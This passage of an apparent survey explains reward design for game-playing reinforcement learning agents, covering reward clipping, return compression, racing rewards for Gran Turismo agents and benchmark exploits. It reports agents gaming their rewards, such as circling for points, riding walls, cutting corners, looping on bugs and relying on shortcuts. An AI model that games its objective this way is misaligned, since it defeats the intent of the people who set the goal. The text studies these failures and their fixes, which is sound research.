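where μ_V is the typical value along those routes and C is the same for every game. The paper names Pitfall and Skiing as games where the agent needs to know the relative size of rewards and penalties. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) extends Pop-Art to agents that learn several tasks at once.

### The square-root transform

*Observe and Look Further* leaves the rewards alone and compresses the agent's estimates of return with the function

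h(z) = sign(z) × (√(|z| + 1) − 1) + 0.01 × z

A return of 100 becomes about 10, and a return of 10,000 becomes about 199. To train the network, the agent converts its estimate for the next screen back to points, adds the reward and compresses the result:

target = h(reward + γ × h⁻¹(highest estimate on the next screen))

Because h is always increasing, a larger return stays larger after compression. The paper proves that compression therefore leaves the best policy unchanged in deterministic games.

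This guarantee fails when outcomes are random, because the network then learns the average of the compressed returns, which differs from the compressed value of the average return. Suppose one action always earns 400 points, while another earns 1,000 or nothing with equal probability. The gamble averages 500 points, so it is the better choice. But h(400) is about 23.0, while the average of h(1,000) and h(0) is about 20.3, which corresponds to a certain return of about 325 points. The agent therefore chooses the safe action.

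With losses, the bias reverses, and the agent takes risks too readily. The proof no longer applies under the stricter test rules, because sticky actions make every Atari game somewhat random. The paper also proves that learning settles on stable values in random games if the discount factor is small enough. For this choice of h, that proof requires a factor below about 0.02, but the agent used 0.999. The researchers acknowledge this and leave the question to later work.

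With a larger network, Ape-X DQfD beat the average human score in 40 of 42 games. In a test on six games, removing the transform left training stable but significantly lowered scores. Replacing it with Pop-Art also lowered scores, possibly because the human demonstrations contained large rewards from the start, before Pop-Art's averages had time to adapt.

### Logarithmic rewards

DQfD, the agent from *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, compresses each reward before adding it up:

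training reward = sign(r) × ln(1 + |r|)

Logarithmic scaling keeps large rewards above small ones but changes their proportions. A reward of 1,000 points counts for about 2.9 times as much as a reward of 10, instead of 100 times as much. In the maze example, collecting coins is worth 30 × ln(11) = 71.9 a minute and hunting monsters is worth 2 × ln(501) = 12.4, so the agent still prefers coins. It would need to catch 12 monsters a minute for hunting to be worth more, compared with 31 under clipping and one with the original points.

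Compressing the return has a very different effect from compressing each reward. The square-root transform compresses the total after adding up the points, so 1,000 points from two monsters are still worth more than 300 points from 30 coins.

### Ranks in evolution strategies

Evolution strategies avoid the problem of scale because they use only the order of the final scores. OpenAI's version replaces the score of each copy of the agent with a rank between 0 and 1. Chrabaszcz and colleagues write that ranking reduces the influence of extreme scores and makes the search less likely to get stuck early.

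Random outcomes can distort this method too, this time by favouring gambling. Suppose half of the 798 copies always earn 600 points, while the other half earn either 1,000 or nothing with equal probability. About 200 of the gambling copies will score 1,000, more than enough to fill the 50 places that count towards the next network, even though gambling earns only 500 points on average.

### Symlog and two-hot predictions

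DreamerV3, published in *Nature* in 2025, learns a model of its environment and practises inside it. It uses the same settings for a wide range of tasks, so it also has to deal with rewards of very different sizes. Sullivan and colleagues describe its two main tools for this. Symlog compresses a number, and symexp reverses the compression:

symlog(x) = sign(x) × ln(|x| + 1)
symexp(x) = sign(x) × (e^|x| − 1)

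Small numbers hardly change, while 1,000 becomes 6.9 and a million becomes 13.8.

In two-hot encoding, the network does not predict a single number. It spreads its prediction over 255 evenly spaced values, called bins, from −20 to 20. On the symlog scale, these cover returns up to about 485 million points, well above the Video Pinball record. A return that falls between two bins gives some weight to each:

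weight on lower bin = (upper bin − x) ÷ (upper bin − lower bin)
weight on upper bin = (x − lower bin) ÷ (upper bin − lower bin)

A return of 1,000 points lies between the bins at about 6.77 and 6.93, which get 13% and 87% of the weight. The network learns to predict these percentages, so a huge return no longer produces a huge error.

As with the square root, the order of the steps matters when outcomes are random. If the agent averages on the symlog scale and then converts back to points, it values the gamble between 1,000 points and nothing at about 31 points. If it converts each bin to points first and then averages, it gets roughly 500, the correct value.

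Sullivan and colleagues added DreamerV3's techniques to PPO and tested the modified agent on 57 Atari games. Without reward clipping, symlog greatly raised PPO's scores, and all the techniques together recovered most of the performance PPO had with clipping. With clipping, the techniques made little difference. Two-hot encoding seemed to do more harm than good. Ordinary PPO with clipping still performed slightly better, and the researchers call clipping "a simple and strong baseline that is hard to beat".

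### Changing the goal or only the scale

The table shows each method applied to the maze example, where collecting earns 300 points and hunting earns 1,000. Pop-Art's figures are calculated as if these two returns were the only data.

| Method | Collecting | Hunting | Is the best policy unchanged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped rewards | 30 | 2 | Not in general |
| Logarithmic rewards | 71.9 | 12.4 | Not in general |
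| Rewards divided by the largest | 0.6 | 2 | Yes |
| Pop-Art | −1 | 1 | Yes |
| Square root of the return | 19.3 | 40.6 | Yes, if outcomes are certain |
| Symlog of the return | 5.7 | 6.9 | Yes, if outcomes are certain or the agent averages in points |
| Rank of the total | Second | First | Yes, if outcomes are certain |

Clipping and logarithmic rewards change the agent's goal, so even a perfect learner could end up with the wrong strategy. The other methods mainly change how the agent represents or compares returns, but they can still affect which policy it finds because they make some values easier to learn than others. In Star Gunner, for example, Pop-Art kept the goal the same, but the agent failed to learn the game.

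### Who still clips?

Clipping is still in use. The agent in *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) trains on rewards of −1, 0 and 1, but the paper reports results in raw game points. Readers can't tell from these scores that the agent was pursuing a different goal.

The original reason for clipping may be weaker now. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) reports that Adam, a common training algorithm that adjusts the size of each weight's updates, seems to cancel many of the differences in scale. But clipping takes one line of code and works well in most games, so researchers studying something else have little reason to replace it.

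### How much odd play does clipping explain?

Clipping explains well why agents avoid strikes in Bowling and ignore ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man, but it explains much less about score loops. Toromanoff and colleagues suggested that clipping might have made the Kangaroo problem worse. Results from van Hasselt and colleagues allow a rough check of clipping's role in four of the five games where Toromanoff's agents got stuck.

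| Game | Double DQN, clipped | Double DQN with Pop-Art | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Heist | 1,031 | 1,103 | +7% |
| Kangaroo | 12,992 | 13,150 | +1% |
| Krull | 7,921 | 9,745 | +23% |
| Tutankham | 218 | 184 | −16% |

If clipping had been the main reason agents stayed in these loops, removing it should have raised the scores far more. This suggests that poor exploration was the larger problem, though the comparison is indirect because Toromanoff's team used Rainbow and nobody has reported whether these Double DQN agents looped. Ape-X DQfD scored 47,677 in Kangaroo, but it had human demonstrations of how to get further.

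Agents also find exploits without clipping, such as the extra-life loop in Krull and the Q\*bert bug. An agent trained without clipping may be more likely to exploit a bug that gives a single enormous reward, because clipping would reduce that reward to 1.

Clipping can also protect an agent from faults in the scoring software. When the score rolls over, a clipped agent receives a reward of −1 instead of almost minus a million. This probably explains why Toromanoff's Rainbow agent kept playing Asterix almost perfectly while its reported scores collapsed. Go-Explore trained on rewards that kept their proportions, so its developers had to patch the software to prevent a rollover from producing a huge penalty.

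## Why do racing agents cut corners and ride along walls, and how are rewards written to stop them?

In the Atari experiments, researchers used the games' own points, at most rescaling them. In a racing game, the natural measure is lap time, but it is available only once a lap and gives an agent little information about any single turn or use of the brakes. Researchers therefore write their own rewards for racing agents. Most use a progress reward, which increases with the distance covered along the track. On its own, this reward gives agents a reason to leave the track for a shorter route and to use walls to turn without braking.

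### What a progress reward pays for

Fuchs, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, find the point on the track's centre line nearest to the car and pay the agent for how far that point has moved:

progress reward = position along the centre line now − position one step earlier

Suppose a reward gives one point per metre of progress along the centre line, and a bend is a half circle with a radius of 50 metres. A car that follows the centre line at 25 metres per second covers 157 metres in 6.3 seconds and earns 157 points. A car that drives straight across the grass at the same speed covers 100 metres in 4 seconds and earns the same 157 points. It can earn another 57 in the 2.3 seconds it saves. The car cutting across receives the 157 points all at once, because the nearest point on the centre line jumps from one end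 of the bend to the other when the car is halfway across.

Riding along a wall pays for a different reason. A car that enters a bend too fast slides outwards until it hits the wall, which turns it in the direction of the road. The impact costs some speed, but braking may cost more. Ignoring discounting, the agent compares

gain = time saved × speed after the bend
cost = penalty per step × number of steps touching the wall

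With no penalty for touching the wall, an agent scores more by riding it whenever that saves time. If riding the wall through a bend saves 0.3 seconds overall compared with braking, and the car leaves the bend at 40 metres per second, the agent gains 12 metres of progress, or 12 points at one point per metre. If the agent acts ten times a second and touches the wall for two seconds, the contact lasts 20 steps, so braking is the better choice only if the penalty is above 0.6 points per step.

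Fuchs and colleagues point out that discounting makes braking less attractive, because the agent loses progress immediately and gets the benefit later. For one of their cars, they used a discount factor of 0.98 with ten decisions a second, so a metre of progress five seconds away counts for 0.36 of a metre. If braking loses 10 metres now and gains 20 metres five seconds later, the gain counts for only 7.3 metres, so the agent doesn't brake. Raising the discount factor to 0.9896 makes the same gain count for 11.9 metres, which is enough for the agent to brake.

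### The rally car on the guard rail

An early example comes from World Rally Championship 6, a rally game with realistic physics. *End-to-End Race Driving with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaritz et al., 2018) describes training an agent that saw only the road ahead and its own speed. The paper builds on the team's preliminary work (Perot et al., 2017).

They started with a reward that earlier researchers had used in a simpler racing game. In its simplest form, it is v × cos α, where v is the car's speed and α is the angle between the car and the road. A car gets the full reward for driving along the road and nothing for driving across it. This didn't stop the car from sliding along the guard rail, because the rail follows the road and keeps α close to zero.

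Jaritz and colleagues added a penalty for the car's distance d from the middle of the road. They also tried two versions that account for the road's width w. The table shows the reward a car would receive for driving parallel to a road 8 metres wide, with all distances in metres.

| Reward formula | Middle of the road | Edge of the road | One metre beyond the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| v × cos α | v | v | v |
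| v × (cos α − d) | v | −3v | −4v |
| v × (cos α − max(d − w/2, 0)) | v | v | 0 |
| v × (cos α − 1/(1 + e^(−4(d − w/2)))) | v | 0.5v | 0.02v |

In tests on a single track, the car hit something 9.2 times per kilometre and averaged 106.3 km/h with the original reward. With the simple distance penalty, it hit something 2.3 times per kilometre and averaged 91.4 km/h. All three new rewards greatly reduced collisions. The version that ignores distance until the car leaves the road did worst of the three, perhaps because it gives the agent no gradual signal to learn from.

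At these average speeds, the agent takes 33.9 seconds to drive a kilometre with the original reward and 39.4 seconds with the distance penalty. The original reward would therefore have been better if speed had been the only aim, even though its agent hit the rail. Jaritz and colleagues were also interested in ordinary driving, where collisions matter more than a few seconds.

The distance penalty had another drawback. A fast driver uses the whole width of the road to take bends in a wider curve, but this agent tried to stay in the middle and didn't learn to take the inside of a turn. The researchers attribute this to a lack of anticipation. The discount factor may have contributed. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) gives it as 0.99 with 30 decisions a second, so a reward three seconds away counted for only about 40% of its value.

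### A wall penalty that grows with speed

Fuchs and colleagues were trying to beat the fastest human laps in Gran Turismo Sport, a PlayStation 4 racing simulator, so they didn't want to keep their car in the middle of the road. They used the progress reward, which doesn't depend on the car's distance from the centre line. Without a wall penalty, their agents ground along the walls in sharp curves instead of braking.

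A fixed penalty for touching a wall didn't work either. If it was too small, the agent ignored it, and if it was too large, the agent braked fully and stood still to avoid any risk of contact. The researchers then made the penalty grow with the square of the speed:

reward = progress − 0.0005 × speed², while the car touches a wall
reward = progress, otherwise

The researchers say they square the speed for a physical reason: a car loses more when it hits a wall with more energy. The formula also keeps the penalty small for a beginner that touches walls slowly while it learns to steer. A car that scrapes along 20 metres of wall takes 20 steps at 10 metres per second, but 5 steps at 40. With a fixed penalty of 1 point per step, the slow car would lose 20 points and the fast one 5. With the squared penalty, assuming the researchers measured speed in metres per second, the slow car loses 1 point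 and the fast one 4.

The squared penalty doesn't rule out all wall contact. In the earlier example, where the car saves 0.3 seconds by touching the wall for two seconds, whether this increases the total reward depends on its speed during contact.

| Speed along the wall | Gain in progress | Total penalty | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s | 12 | 4 | +8 |
| 30 m/s | 12 | 9 | +3 |
| 40 m/s | 12 | 16 | −4 |

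Slow wall contact could still benefit the agent if it saved as much time as fast contact, but a slow car gains less by not braking.

With this reward, the agent learned to brake before sharp curves and use the full width of the track. It beat the fastest human lap in all three car and track combinations tested, against more than 50,000 players in two of them. It no longer needed the walls to turn, but it still drove so close to them that an expert player said copying its line would end in wall contact 999 times out of 1,000.

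### The rewards behind Gran Turismo Sophy

Racing against other cars requires more rules. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes Gran Turismo Sophy (GT Sophy), an agent that Sony AI trained to race in the same simulator. Its reward is a weighted sum of up to eight terms. The table leaves out the weights, which the researchers set by hand for each track.

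| Term | What the agent receives at each step |
|---|---|
| Course progress | Metres gained along the centre line, or nothing while off course |
| Off-course penalty | −(time off course) × speed² |
| Wall penalty | −(time touching a wall) × speed² |
| Tyre-slip penalty | A deduction when the tyres slide in a different direction from where they point |
| Passing bonus | Metres gained on nearby opponents, minus metres lost to them |
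| Any-collision penalty | −1 while touching another car, whoever is at fault |
| Rear-end penalty | −(difference in velocity)² when hitting a car in front |
| Unsporting-collision penalty | −1 for certain collisions that are probably the agent's fault |

Not counting progress while the car is off course removes most of the reward for cutting across the half-circle bend. The car that crosses the grass gets no points for four seconds and then 57 in the remaining 2.3 seconds, compared with 157 for the car that stays on the road. A brief cut could still increase the total reward. A car that leaves the track for 0.2 seconds at 40 metres per second loses credit for 8 metres of progress, but if the cut saves 0.3 seconds, the car can cover another 12 metres in that time. The separate off-course penalty makes such cuts less attractive.

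The researchers adjusted this penalty for the Circuit de la Sarthe, home of the 24 Hours of Le Mans, where the cars are much faster and the corners especially easy to cut. With the penalty based on the square of speed, a tenth of a second off course at 300 km/h would bring a penalty of 9,000 points before weighting, four times as much as at 150 km/h. To keep the numbers from becoming too large, they multiplied by speed instead. They then doubled the penalty in the first and last chicanes, which are tight sequences of alternating turns.

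In a test on the Lago Maggiore track, removing the off-course penalty reduced the share of laps within the boundaries from 98% to 90%. It also slowed the average lap from 114.47 to 115.07 seconds. The paper doesn't explain why, but the penalty evidently helped the agent learn both to stay on course and to drive faster.

### Test drivers, stewards and race results

Wurman and colleagues had more trouble with collisions between cars than with walls. In competitive racing, human judges called stewards decide which contacts deserve a penalty, and their rulings depend on the situation. The game gave the agent only a signal that two cars had touched. The researchers tried to work out which driver was to blame and penalise the agent accordingly, but stewards and test drivers judged the resulting agents much too aggressive. In the final version, the researchers penalised every collision and deducted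 more for those that a steward would probably find unacceptable.

People also helped choose the final agent. The researchers saved thousands of policies during training and used automatic tests to narrow them down. A committee then reviewed the results and videos, the remaining policies raced one another, and test drivers at Polyphony Digital, the game's developer, raced against the finalists. The team used a separate policy for the crowded start at Sarthe, covering the first 2,100 metres. They tried many variations of the reward before finding one that the test drivers considered acceptable.

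In the *Peer Review File* published with the paper, one referee objected that almost every part of the system relied on human expertise. The researchers replied that human judgement was necessary because nobody had a precise definition of sportsmanship. Their experience supports this answer, since the more detailed rules about blame had produced drivers that the stewards disliked.

In July 2021, GT Sophy beat three top drivers in time trials, where each car has the track to itself. The table also includes earlier results from Fuchs and colleagues, who compared their agent with the fastest lap among thousands of players.

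| Agent and setting | Agent's lap (seconds) | Human lap (seconds) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuchs and colleagues, setting A | 75.913 | 76.062 | 0.149 |
| Fuchs and colleagues, setting B | 99.408 | 99.445 | 0.037 |
| Fuchs and colleagues, setting C | 126.701 | 127.319 | 0.618 |
| GT Sophy, Dragon Trail Seaside | 106.417 | 107.964 | 1.547 |
| GT Sophy, Lago Maggiore | 114.249 | 114.466 | 0.217 |
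| GT Sophy, Circuit de la Sarthe | 193.080 | 194.888 | 1.808 |

Like Atari scores, these times depend on the version of the game. An update in April 2020 changed how one of Fuchs's cars handled, so the human times for settings A and C were no longer a fair comparison. The team retrained the agent for setting A, and it beat new human laps by 0.089 seconds. People also improved after seeing GT Sophy drive. Valerio Gallo, who lost the Maggiore time trial, later lapped in 114.181 seconds, faster than the agent's time in the event.

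Four copies of GT Sophy lost a team competition to four human drivers in July by 86 points to 70. After changes to the training, network and rewards, they won the October rematch by 104 to 52. In the Sarthe race, the agents received two penalties for excessive contact, while the human team received one penalty and two warnings. Both teams received several smaller penalties for leaving the track, mostly in the final chicane, so the doubled off-course penalty had made cutting that corner less attractive but had not stopped the agents from doing it.

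### Why driving in circles earns nothing

The passing bonus in GT Sophy's reward deducts points when an opponent gains ground. Without this deduction, the agent could collect the bonus repeatedly by letting a car past and overtaking it again. Wurman and colleagues included the deduction to prevent such loops and to encourage the agent to defend its position.

This uses the same principle as potential-based shaping, a method that Ng, Harada and Russell published in 1999. Shaping means adding rewards to help an agent learn, and Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, cite the 1999 work for the result that it can leave the best policy unchanged. The designer gives each state of the game a number Φ, called its potential, and pays the agent for the change:

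bonus = γ × Φ(new state) − Φ(old state)

where γ is the discount factor. Over three steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

γΦ(s1) − Φ(s0) + γ²Φ(s2) − γΦ(s1) + γ³Φ(s3) − γ²Φ(s2) = γ³Φ(s3) − Φ(s0)

The intermediate terms cancel, so the total bonus depends only on where the agent starts and ends and how many steps it takes. Without discounting, any route that returns to its starting state earns no net bonus. With discounting, if the potentials are bounded, an agent that plays forever receives a total bonus of −Φ(s0) whatever it does, so the bonuses can't change which policy is best. If episodes end, the same result requires a potential of zero at the end.

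A progress reward resembles this bonus without discounting, with position along the track as the potential. Driving forwards 100 metres and back earns 100 − 100 = 0 points, so a boat in CoastRunners that earned only progress would have gained nothing overall from circling in the lagoon. If the agent discounts future rewards but the formula leaves out γ, driving forwards and then back yields a very small net gain, because the later loss is discounted more. Driving on earns far more, so this is unlikely to matter in practice.

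On a track 5,800 metres long, the car's measured position drops from 5,800 to 0 when it finishes a lap. If the software subtracted the old position from the new one, the agent would lose 5,800 points at the start line and earn nothing for the complete lap. Racing software therefore has to keep counting across the line, so that each lap earns 5,800 points. Because a lap then earns points even though it returns the car to where it started, the progress reward becomes the agent's actual goal instead of a neutral aid to learning.

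The correction must work in both directions. Suppose a programmer adds 5,800 whenever the position falls sharply, but forgets about cars that reverse over the line. When a car does this, its position jumps from 0 to 5,800, which the software counts as almost a whole lap of progress. Driving forward over the line again loses the agent no points, so it could earn about 5,800 points each time it backed up and drove forward again.

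Rewarding an agent only for changes in position doesn't stop it from cutting corners. The intermediate positions cancel when the changes are added up, so a car that crosses the grass earns as much reward as one that follows the road, and earns it sooner. Scraping along a wall doesn't reduce the total either. Researchers need separate penalties for both, or a rule that withholds reward for progress while the car is off course.

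Rewarding total progress doesn't by itself reward speed. *Reward Signal Design for Autonomous Racing* (2021) scales progress by track length so that a full lap earns a fixed amount, and it adds 1 point for completing the lap and deducts 1 for a crash. Without discounting, which makes later rewards count for less, a slow lap and a fast one would earn the same. Discounting or a fixed time limit gives the agent a reason to hurry. Fuchs and colleagues used training episodes of 100 seconds, and Wurman and colleagues used 150 seconds, so a faster car covered more distance in each episode.

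Preventing loops also doesn't guarantee good tactics. J. Christian Gerdes, who refereed the GT Sophy paper and works on automated race cars, noticed that three copies of the agent had fallen behind the leaders while racing one another at Seaside in July 2021. He suspected that they had mistimed attempts to pass, and blamed a passing bonus that works over too short a time. With GT Sophy's discount factor of 0.9896 and ten decisions a second, a reward 30 seconds away is discounted to about 4% of its value. An agent could therefore prefer gaining a few metres on a nearby car now to being in a better position at the end of the lap.

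### When penalties make an agent timid

Heavy penalties can stop an agent from racing at all, as when Fuchs's cars stood still to avoid the walls. GT Sophy had a milder version of this problem at Sarthe, where raising the penalty for any collision made it very timid. The researchers therefore added the unsporting-collision penalty for that track. It applied when the agent hit a car from behind or from the side on a straight, or collided in a curve without having been hit from behind.

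An invented example shows why one penalty may not be enough. A fair pass gains 20 points and has a 10% risk of contact, while barging past gains 60 points and has a 20% risk. The agent gives up the fair pass if a collision costs more than 200 points, but it keeps barging unless a collision costs more than 300. No single penalty gives the right behaviour. With 100 points for any collision and another 250 for an unsporting one, the expected results are

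fair pass: 20 − 0.1 × 100 = +10
barging: 60 − 0.2 × 350 = −10

The agent now attempts only the fair pass. This requires software that can distinguish the two kinds of contact, which Wurman and colleagues found difficult.

Agents trained without some of the collision penalties were more aggressive, and the test drivers and stewards considered them much too unsportsmanlike. An agent that practised only against the game's built-in drivers also became too aggressive, while one that practised against aggressive opponents became less competitive. The penalty weights therefore have to suit the other cars as well as the track.

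### Does a reward tuned for one agent work for another?

Researchers usually adjust reward weights until their agent behaves well. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 experts and found that 92% had used trial and error for their most recent reward. Trial and error risks overfitting, where a reward works well with the algorithm and settings used to tune it but badly with others.

Booth and colleagues tested this in a small grid world where an agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and success is measured by how many of 200 steps it spends not hungry. They compared 5,196 reward functions, each assigning a reward to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The functions' rankings under different discount factors, learning rates or algorithms were largely uncorrelated. One function gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.5 for only hungry, 1 for only thirsty and 0 for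 neither. Agents trained on it did well with a discount factor of 0.8 and badly with 0.99.

The researchers also asked 30 experts to design a reward for this task and choose an algorithm and settings. 68% overfitted their reward to the algorithm and settings they chose, and 53% wrote a reward whose best policy was not the one they wanted. Many had treated the reward numbers as a judgement of how good each situation was, but the algorithm adds them up over time. Someone trying to stop a racing agent from scraping walls could make the same mistake by choosing a penalty that looks large for one step but is smaller than the reward for progress over a whole bend.

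A grid world is much simpler than a racing simulator, so these percentages may not apply to racing. But in the earlier braking example, changing the discount factor from 0.98 to 0.9896 also reversed the agent's choice, even though the reward was identical. Results from F1TENTH, a competition platform for small autonomous race cars, also suggest that a reward's success depends on the setting. According to *Unifying F1TENTH Autonomous Racing* (2024), agents trained in simulation on a plain progress reward completed only about 50% of a lap on average. Agents reached about 70% with a reward based on heading and distance from the centre line, and about 90% with one that compares their driving with a precomputed racing line. These agents trained for 50,000 steps, while GT Sophy accumulated more than 45,000 hours of driving, so the agents using the progress reward may just have needed more training.

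### Newer agents and automatic reward design

Later Gran Turismo agents keep the same basic reward. In *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo*, Vasco, Seno and colleagues (2024) trained an agent for Gran Turismo 7 that drives using a small camera image and measurements from the car. They say the off-course penalty is meant to prevent corner-cutting, and the wall penalty is meant to stop the agent from using walls to change direction quickly. Both penalties multiply time by speed, which gives the distance travelled off course or along the wall, so a car that scrapes 20 metres of wall gets the same penalty at any speed.

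The agent's best lap was faster than every human player's in three settings, each with more than 130,000 participants. It beat the fastest human in 94.0% of its laps at Monza, 99.8% in Tokyo and all of them at Spa.

Language models can now write such rewards. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, asked one for a reward that would make an agent win races while following the rules and showing good sportsmanship. The system worked in rounds:

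1. A language model wrote ten reward functions as computer code.
2. A filter kept the five that agreed best with earlier judgements of driving.
3. The researchers trained an agent on each.
4. A model that can interpret video compared the agents in pairs and chose the best.
5. A person watched the winner and described what needed to change, and the next round began.

All 200 reward functions that Ma and colleagues analysed rewarded progress, penalised leaving the track and discouraged collisions in some way. Only 3.5% specifically penalised overtaking while off the track. Some agents still took illegal shortcuts, so the researchers couldn't judge them by finishing position alone. They also measured time spent off course and in contact with other cars, and ranked an agent last if it exceeded the worst figure among five copies of GT Sophy.

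After four rounds of feedback from a person watching the driving, all ten final agents passed this test, and three finished higher on average than GT Sophy. When a language model gave the feedback instead, only three of ten passed, mainly because the others spent too much time off course or in collisions. Automatic design reduced the work of writing reward formulas, but human feedback still made a large difference. The test's limits also favour GT Sophy, as the researchers acknowledge, because copies of it pass by definition.

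The definition of a shortcut has also changed. In the 2022 work, a car was off course when at least three tyres were out of bounds, so an agent could put two wheels over the line without penalty. The newer GT Sophy reward in Ma's paper penalises the time that any tyre spends off course, so the same driving would be penalised.

*Vision based driving agent for race car simulation environments* (2025) also combines rewards for progress with penalties. It rewards the agent for time gained against a reference lap, which reduces to progress per step if the reference car drives at a constant speed. It penalizes the agent for leaving the track, turning back, damaging the car and making too little progress.

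*Training a Conditioned Video Game Agent on a VLM Annotated Dataset* (2026) instead uses a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, to label training data for an agent that plays Trackmania, an arcade racing game. The agent receives an instruction about how to drive. The researchers used the car's exact position only to check the results. One check gives full marks while the car is in the central 40% of the track and reduces them steadily to zero at the edges.

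Measuring the car's position shows whether the agent obeys an instruction to stay near the middle of the track, but not whether it drives fast or fairly. Trackmania players allow some physics glitches in competition and ban others, so the car's position can't be used to determine which of an agent's tricks they would accept.

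## How are exploits noticed, should their scores count, and what have benchmark maintainers changed?

Researchers who trained racing agents could check for cars scraping walls and ask test drivers for their opinions. In other games, people mostly noticed an exploit or a scoring fault because something besides the score looked odd or the score was too high to believe.

| Case | How people noticed | Main cause | Response |
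|---|---|---|---|
| CoastRunners: circling | Watching the agent play | Scoring rule | Proposals only |
| Krull: extra-life loop | Play that ended only at the frame cap | Scoring rule | None beyond the cap |
| Q\*bert: blinking pyramid | Implausible score and video | Game program | Players repeated it on a console |
| Montezuma's Revenge: treasure room curse | Best routes used a bug that players had listed | Game program | Filter the routes |
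| Montezuma's Revenge: middle-room bug | Search stuck on one level | Probably the game program | Automatic image check |
| Asterix: score rollover | Learning curve that climbed, then collapsed | Six-digit score, misread by the ALE | Ignore huge losses |
| BattleZone: hanging | Run that never ended | Probably the emulator | Stop after five minutes without reward |
| Atlantis: 2,311,815 points | Score impossible in 30 minutes | Probably a longer episode cap | A later paper questioned it |
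| Pokémon Red: healing loop | 399 heals per episode, against 23 for people | Training reward | Remove the healing reward |
| Gran Turismo Sport: riding walls | Cars grinding along walls in sharp curves | Training reward | Penalty that grows with speed |

Watching the agent play is the easiest check, but it can miss an exploit that works only some of the time. In Q\*bert, 22 of the 30 test games looked ordinary, so someone who watched three at random would have had a 38% chance of missing the bug. Watching the highest-scoring games first avoids this problem, but it doesn't help when the agent makes moves that look right for the wrong reasons.

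### The Pong agent that watched its opponent

An agent can score well by using a shortcut, a cue that usually points to the right action in training but isn't what the researchers thought it had learned to use. The agent does earn these points, but its skill is narrower than it appears.

In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and the game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball with a slight delay. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia et al., 2024) reports a correlation of more than 99% between the vertical positions of the ball and the opponent's paddle. An agent can therefore find the right position for its own paddle by watching the opponent's instead of the ball, which may even be easier because the ball flickers.

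The researchers discovered the shortcut because they had built an agent whose decisions a person can read. It works in three stages:

1. The program lists the objects on the screen with their positions, sizes and colours.
2. It calculates relations between them, such as the vertical distance from one object to another.
3. A small neural network learns to choose actions from these relations, and the researchers then convert it into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests.

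The object list came from a tool for Atari games that Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues had built in *OCAtari* (2023). To learn what each of the console's 128 bytes of memory does, they tracked objects on the screen during play and looked for bytes that changed with them. They also altered bytes to see what moved. Reading objects from memory worked for 44 games and was about 50 times as fast as finding them in the picture by colour.

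In Pong, the readable agent's decision tree tested the distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. When the researchers made the opponent's paddle invisible but left it in play, both this agent and ordinary networks trained on the screen image dropped to about the level of random play.

Importance maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most affect a network's output, had not revealed the problem. They highlighted the ball and both paddles, as expected of an agent that understood the game. Such a map can show that the opponent's paddle affects the network's output, but not how the network uses it.

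Once the researchers knew about the shortcut, they could easily remove it by deleting the opponent from the readable agent's list of objects, a list that an ordinary network doesn't have. The agent then learned to play well whether or not the opponent's paddle was visible.

The same method revealed a flaw in the reward in Kangaroo, where the player is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue a young kangaroo. The agent stayed on the bottom floor and punched monkeys, which the researchers say earns more in total than the rescue. When they added a reward based on the distance to the young kangaroo, the agent completed the level.

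### Testing agents on modified games

*HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) extended the hidden-paddle test to 50 variations of 16 games. The games' original source code isn't public, so the software changes them by overwriting bytes of memory while they run. In one version of Pong, the opponent stands still after returning the ball. The software compares the ball's current and previous positions, and whenever the ball is heading towards the agent, it puts the opponent's paddle back where it was.

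Finding the right byte takes some care. Pong stores the opponent's position at addresses 21 and 50, but only changing the value at 21 moves the paddle, because the game overwrites the value at 50 on the next step.

The researchers trained agents with PPO on the original games and tested them on the variations. As a control, they trained other agents directly on the variations. At least three people also played each pair of games, after practising only on the original.

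| Game and change | PPO, original | PPO, changed | PPO trained on the change | People, original | People, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 | −12.2 |
| Freeway: cars all one colour | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 | 29.3 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 | 6,149 |
| Space Invaders: no shields | 724 | 496 | 1,181 | 640 | 726 |
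| Boxing: one arm only | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 | −12.8 |
| Kangaroo: no enemies | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 |

The control matters most in Pong. An agent trained against the lazy opponent won by about 18 points, so the changed game wasn't too hard. The original agent lost by about 13 because it had relied on the opponent's movements. The human players weren't good at either version, but the change hardly affected them.

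In Kangaroo, the original agent's score fell to zero for a different reason. Removing the enemies also removed the monkeys it punched for points. Even the agents trained on the safe version scored nothing, probably because they never found the less frequent rewards higher up. The drop shows where the original agent got its points, but not that it misread the screen.

In 2025, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* reported a larger test by some of the same researchers, using a collection that had grown to more than 224 variations. They tested DQN, PPO, IMPALA and several other agents, which had trained for 200 million frames with sticky actions. Some variations were very small, such as moving the shields in Space Invaders by one to three pixels.

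The researchers also recruited human players for 15 of the games (the paper gives both 128 and 134 as the number of players). Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it and a simplified version for 15 minutes each. On the simplified versions, people's scores rose in 13 games, fell slightly in Bank Heist and fell clearly in Ms. Pac-Man. IMPALA, the most robust of the agents trained on the screen image, lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15 games.

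Readable agents did better, with losses below 30% in nine of the games. Changes of colour hardly affected them because they received a list of objects instead of an image. They still did badly in most games where the rules of play had changed.

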